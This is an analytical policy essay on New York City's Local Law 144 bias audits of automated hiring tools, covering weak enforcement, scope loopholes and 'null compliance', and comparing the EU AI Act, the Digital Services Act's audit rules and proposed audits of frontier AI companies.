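In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about AEDTs that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their blog post, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, is from DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits itself.

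DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with public audits, so they had at least tried to comply, or wanted to appear to. The comparison shows that DCWP checked published audits poorly, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

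The review challenges one claim in *Null Compliance*, that the law gives DCWP no proactive powers of investigation. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could ask an employer how it uses its software, even though outsiders may be unable to tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Some of the problem would then come from DCWP's choices rather than the law's wording.

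DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, which were the changes most likely to reach employers with no published audit.

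Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026, and the agency has gained staff, money and a research and analytics division. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their AI tools, including AEDTs, and noted that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

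This makes it riskier for firms to exempt themselves than it was in 2023, but the 2023 test for which tools are covered still appears to be in force. An investigator could find out how the retailer in the earlier example ranks its applicants and still have to accept that its 50–50 formula puts the software outside the law.

### Defining scope by what the software does

*Null Compliance* proposes changing the test for coverage so that the law applies to any system that turns data about job seekers into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result or what technique the developer used. The bank and the retailer would both need an audit. The researchers consider this the most important change, though they also discuss a public register, a minimum impact ratio and legal protection for employers that publish.

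The researchers acknowledge that the current test gives employers a reason to rely less on software. The proposal would remove that reason, because a firm would no longer gain anything under the law by making its tool a minor factor. A definition that ignores how a system was built might also cover a spreadsheet that adds up test scores, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a small business that uses one should pay for an annual audit.

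The change would not end null compliance either, because a missing audit could still mean that the employer has no such software. But if a journalist or rejected applicant learned from a vendor's customer list that the employer uses a scoring tool, they would have good grounds for a complaint, even without knowing how much weight the hiring manager gives the score.

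## What would make an audit mandate hold firms to account?

A disclosure law can hold a firm to account only if every step in a series works. Under Local Law 144, an auditor is supposed to test the hiring tool, the employer to publish the result, and job seekers to find and understand it. Job seekers can then avoid the employer or sue, which should give employers and vendors a reason to make their tools fairer. Policy scholars call such a series of expected steps a theory of change. Groves and colleagues call this one "faulty", and both their paper and *Null Compliance* find problems at every step.

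### Where the chain breaks

Employers can escape the first two steps by deciding that the law doesn't cover their tool, or by keeping a bad audit private. Even a published audit may be hard to find, because the city keeps no central collection. The employers studied in *Null Compliance* put their audits in website footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents that trained students thought might be bias audits actually were.

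A job seeker who finds the right document then has to understand it. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report to which Vecchione contributed, reproduces an audit prepared for NBC that covers more than four million applicants. For Hispanic or Latino applicants, the audit gives a scoring rate of 45% and an impact ratio of 0.89. To understand these numbers, a reader has to know that 45% of this group scored above the median, compared with 50% of the group with the highest rate, and that a lower ratio is worse. The law doesn't require employers to explain any of this. None of the 13 unique reports in the Cornell study gave enough explanation to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

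Understanding the audit still may not help applicants choose between the tool and a human reviewer. Suppose a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 for Black applicants, while the recruiters who would otherwise read their résumés have a ratio of 0.7. A Black applicant who insisted on a human reviewer would be worse off, but the employer has to publish only the tool's ratio. *Null Compliance* also cites research that casts doubt on notices in general. Reading privacy policies properly would take each person hundreds of hours a year, and equal opportunity statements in job advertisements can reduce applications from minority job seekers.

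Lawsuits are the other way for applicants to pressure employers. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought a published audit could support a lawsuit, but another thought the burden of proof was impossible for an injured job seeker to meet. An impact ratio shows a disparity across thousands of applicants, but doesn't establish why the tool rejected a particular person. The audits also don't cover age or disability, so they provide no evidence for people rejected on those grounds.

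An employer whose audit shows a terrible result can carry on as before, because the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to fix the tool. An employer that wants a fairer tool has to persuade the vendor to build one, but the vendor has no duties under the law. There are two explanations for why vendors have none, and both could be true. Groves and colleagues point mainly to the city's limited power over companies based elsewhere, while Groves, in a separate account, blames lobbying and reports that an early version of the law covered vendors.

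### What the law did change

Vecchione and her co-authors think the law has achieved something, and that it is most likely to help by making employers pause to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Their evidence includes the employer that dropped its tools for New York jobs. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients went through something like "the stages of grief", first insisting that they must have sent the wrong data and eventually accepting the result. The auditor also said the law had got clients thinking about responsible AI.

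This evidence is thin. Auditors stand to gain business when employers change their minds this way, and a few stories can't show how many did. *Null Compliance* adds that if fewer employers use hiring algorithms, algorithmic bias will by definition fall, but overall discrimination may rise or fall, depending on how fair the recruiters are.

### Repairing the chain

Groves and colleagues want future laws to divide responsibility between the vendors that build hiring tools and the employers that use them. A city may struggle to regulate a distant vendor, but a national government or the EU can. One interviewee suggested making vendors publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. This would also let outsiders see which employers were customers and ask why one of them had no audit.

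A regulator could also keep all the audits in one public register, in a consistent format. Groves would add plain-language summaries and a named contact for each audit. Job seekers could then compare employers, though few are likely to check it before every application. Researchers, lawyers and regulators would probably get more use out of the register.

The most consequential remedy is a minimum standard. *Null Compliance* suggests setting a minimum impact ratio, "even if that floor is fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". Groves goes further and proposes that regulators could keep a tool off the market until it passes a test and remove it if it later fails, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs and medical devices. A bad result would then have consequences even if no job seeker acted on it.

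A floor would have drawbacks, however. If 20 men and 20 women apply to a small employer and its tool selects ten men and seven women, the women's ratio is 0.7. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8, so a single applicant could decide whether the employer may keep its software. A floor would also encourage manipulation, and *Null Compliance* warns that measurements become less reliable when important decisions depend on them. An employer that expected to fail would have even more reason to claim that the law didn't apply, so a floor would work badly unless lawmakers also defined the law's scope more strictly.

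Safe harbours would protect employers from some of the legal risk of publishing an audit, making it less dangerous to post a ratio of 0.7. But lawsuits are among the few consequences a bad audit can have in New York, and broad immunity would remove them. *Null Compliance* raises the idea of safe harbours without working out the terms. A narrow version might bar plaintiffs from using a new audit as evidence for six months, while the employer repairs or drops the tool, but let them use any other evidence of discrimination.

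All of this needs a regulator with money, staff and the power to inspect. Groves also wants larger fines, because only about 20 of New York's roughly 200,000 employers had published audits. That argument leaves out null compliance. A better reason to fund enforcement is that even a very large fine won't deter an employer that doesn't expect to pay it.

### The EU AI Act

None of Vecchione's papers on audits analyses the EU's AI Act, so the comparison applies their arguments and is not a view she has stated. The Act treats recruitment software as "high-risk" and puts most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops the system. Providers must manage risks, check their data for bias and keep technical documentation. The Act therefore already does what Groves and colleagues ask for on vendors.

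The Act also has an exemption. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But this exemption is narrower than New York's. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, which should cover most software that scores candidates. The decision also depends mainly on the product's intended purpose, so in the earlier example of a bank and a retailer that use the same résumé scorer, the retailer could not escape the Act by giving its recruiter's rating equal weight.

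A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system, show them to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, reduced the information required for registration but kept the duty to register. Outsiders should therefore be able to look up a tool and see that its maker considers it exempt, which nobody can do in New York. If they can't find the tool, they can't tell whether the provider broke the law or believes its software was never on the list, which is again the problem of null compliance.

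The Act is weaker on audits. For hiring and most other listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to confirm it. The Act doesn't require the assessors to be independent of the team that built the system, so the assessment need not be an audit as Birhane and colleagues define one. The provider also doesn't have to publish impact ratios. An applicant in Berlin will be entitled to know that an employer is using a high-risk system, and in some cases to have its role in a decision explained. But the applicant won't be entitled to the bias figures that an applicant in New York might find.

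Breaking the rules has more serious consequences in Europe. Authorities can demand documentation and training data, order a provider to fix a system, and take the system off the market. They can also fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching most of the high-risk rules. For a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion, the fine could reach €60 million, more than a hundred times the theoretical yearly maximum under Local Law 144.

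The omnibus strengthened enforcement for some systems. According to the amended articles in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office becomes the only supervisor of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can investigate without a complaint, carry out inspections, and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The omnibus also promises the office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money isn't guaranteed.

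The omnibus also lets employers process sensitive data, such as the ethnicity records that some New York auditors lacked, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require them to check for bias.

The high-risk rules won't apply to hiring until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The omnibus postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, so a provider checking its own hiring tool today has no complete set of official standards to check it against. National authorities were also slow to set up their part of the system.

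### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act is closer to the kind of mandate Vecchione and her co-authors discuss. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an annual independent audit. The Commission decides which services qualify, so a company can't exempt itself by describing its software differently. The platform chooses its auditor, as employers do in New York, but must give that auditor access to data and premises. The auditor must not have sold related consulting services to the platform in the previous year, or have audited it for more than ten years in a row.

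The Act also requires a platform to respond if the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive. Within a month, the platform must set out how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. It must later publish the audit and its response, minus confidential information. If the platform rejects a recommendation, it is up to the Commission to show that the platform broke the law.

| | Local Law 144 | AI Act, for hiring tools | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
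|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides scope? | The employer | The provider, but authorities can overrule it | The Commission |
| Who picks the auditor? | The employer | Nobody, as no outside audit is required | The platform |
| What is published? | A summary with impact ratios | Registration details | The audit and the platform's response |
| What follows a bad result? | No duty to act | The provider must fix breaches or face fines and withdrawal | The platform must act or explain; fines if it broke the law |

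Article 37's weakness is what it requires auditors to assess. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the tech industry's power, objected in 2023 that "systemic risks to fundamental rights" was so broad a standard that companies or their auditors could concentrate on the least threatening issues. The consultancy Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods. New York's impact ratio has many flaws, but every auditor there has to answer the same question.

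According to the European Union's omnibus, scrutiny of AI systems built into the largest platforms will also start with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. But authorities need the company's agreement to use information obtained under that law to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa. A company could therefore refuse to let evidence from a platform investigation be used in a case under the AI Act.

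### Auditing frontier AI companies

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies that build the most advanced AI models had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made the commitment under a voluntary White House accord. Vecchione's papers don't discuss the accord, but their arguments suggest what to look for in it.

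The companies will hire the auditors, and contracted auditors can have conflicts of interest. A company may also have to choose its auditor a month before it knows what standards it must meet, because the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

Scope could be as much of a problem as it was in New York. If audits covered only publicly released models, a company could use a more dangerous model internally and truthfully report that every covered model had passed.

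In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues argue for a more demanding system, in which outside experts get secure access to confidential information to check companies' safety and security claims. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. They don't think publication alone is enough, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and hard for non-experts to interpret.

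This avoids the weakest steps in New York's chain, as nobody expects ordinary users to read a technical report and switch to a competitor. But if the public can't see the evidence, it has to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters more. Someone must also be able to act on the findings. Suppose a company claims that its safeguards against cyberattacks fail in 0.1% of attempts, and an auditor finds that they fail in 5%. If the scheme worked like Local Law 144, the company could publish the higher figure and release the model anyway. To prevent this, the rules would need to set a maximum failure rate in advance and specify who can stop the release. Setting that rate may be harder than in hiring, where the four-fifths rule offers a rough threshold.

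### Do audits distract from stronger rules?

The AI Now Institute thinks that better audits would not solve the main problem. Audits and impact assessments prescribe procedures, which large companies can absorb as a cost of doing business. The institute cites Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who worry that this work crowds out a more basic question: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" Software that guesses an applicant's personality from a video could reject people for meaningless reasons and still get a perfect result under Local Law 144, with an impact ratio of 1.0 for every group.

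The institute's criticism also applies to Vecchione's 2021 proposal to bring affected communities back into audits. In its view, involving these communities puts much of the work on the people with the fewest resources and may make the industry look more legitimate. The proposal is easier to defend if someone pays the participants and has to respond to what they find.

New York's experience gives some support to the institute's position. Groves and colleagues studied the debate over the city's audit law and found civil society groups split on whether to revise or scrap it. One local coalition opposed it because it covered hiring but not software that assigns work or disciplines employees. It is much harder to show that the audit law displaced a stronger one, since the city might otherwise have passed nothing. The EU has also combined the two approaches. The omnibus that postponed the high-risk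 rules also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The AI Now Institute also finds some audits useful. It credits external audits with galvanising campaigns against harmful AI, and sees value in regulators' inspections that test a company against a clear legal standard, such as the Australian competition regulator's case against the travel website Trivago. A hiring audit with a minimum ratio would be closer to those inspections than to the audits required by Local Law 144.

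Others think that critics expect too much from a first attempt. Someone who helps companies prepare for audits told Groves and colleagues that the law was "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. *Null Compliance* partly agrees, noting that disclosure laws can build the capacity to comply and give campaigners something to work with. Groves still urges governments to require independent audits. The critics' own research is good evidence for this view, because without the published reports, Gerchick and colleagues could not have measured how much demographic data was missing, and the Comptroller could not have shown how poorly the city checked the audits.

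So far, though, much of the new capacity has served the companies. Groves and colleagues found that consulting and similar services were often becoming the main business of the firms involved in audits. Job seekers have gained much less, and the law doesn't guarantee them a stronger version later. Lawmakers who expect to learn from a weak first version could write the next step into it, for example by requiring only publication for the first two years and a minimum impact ratio after that.
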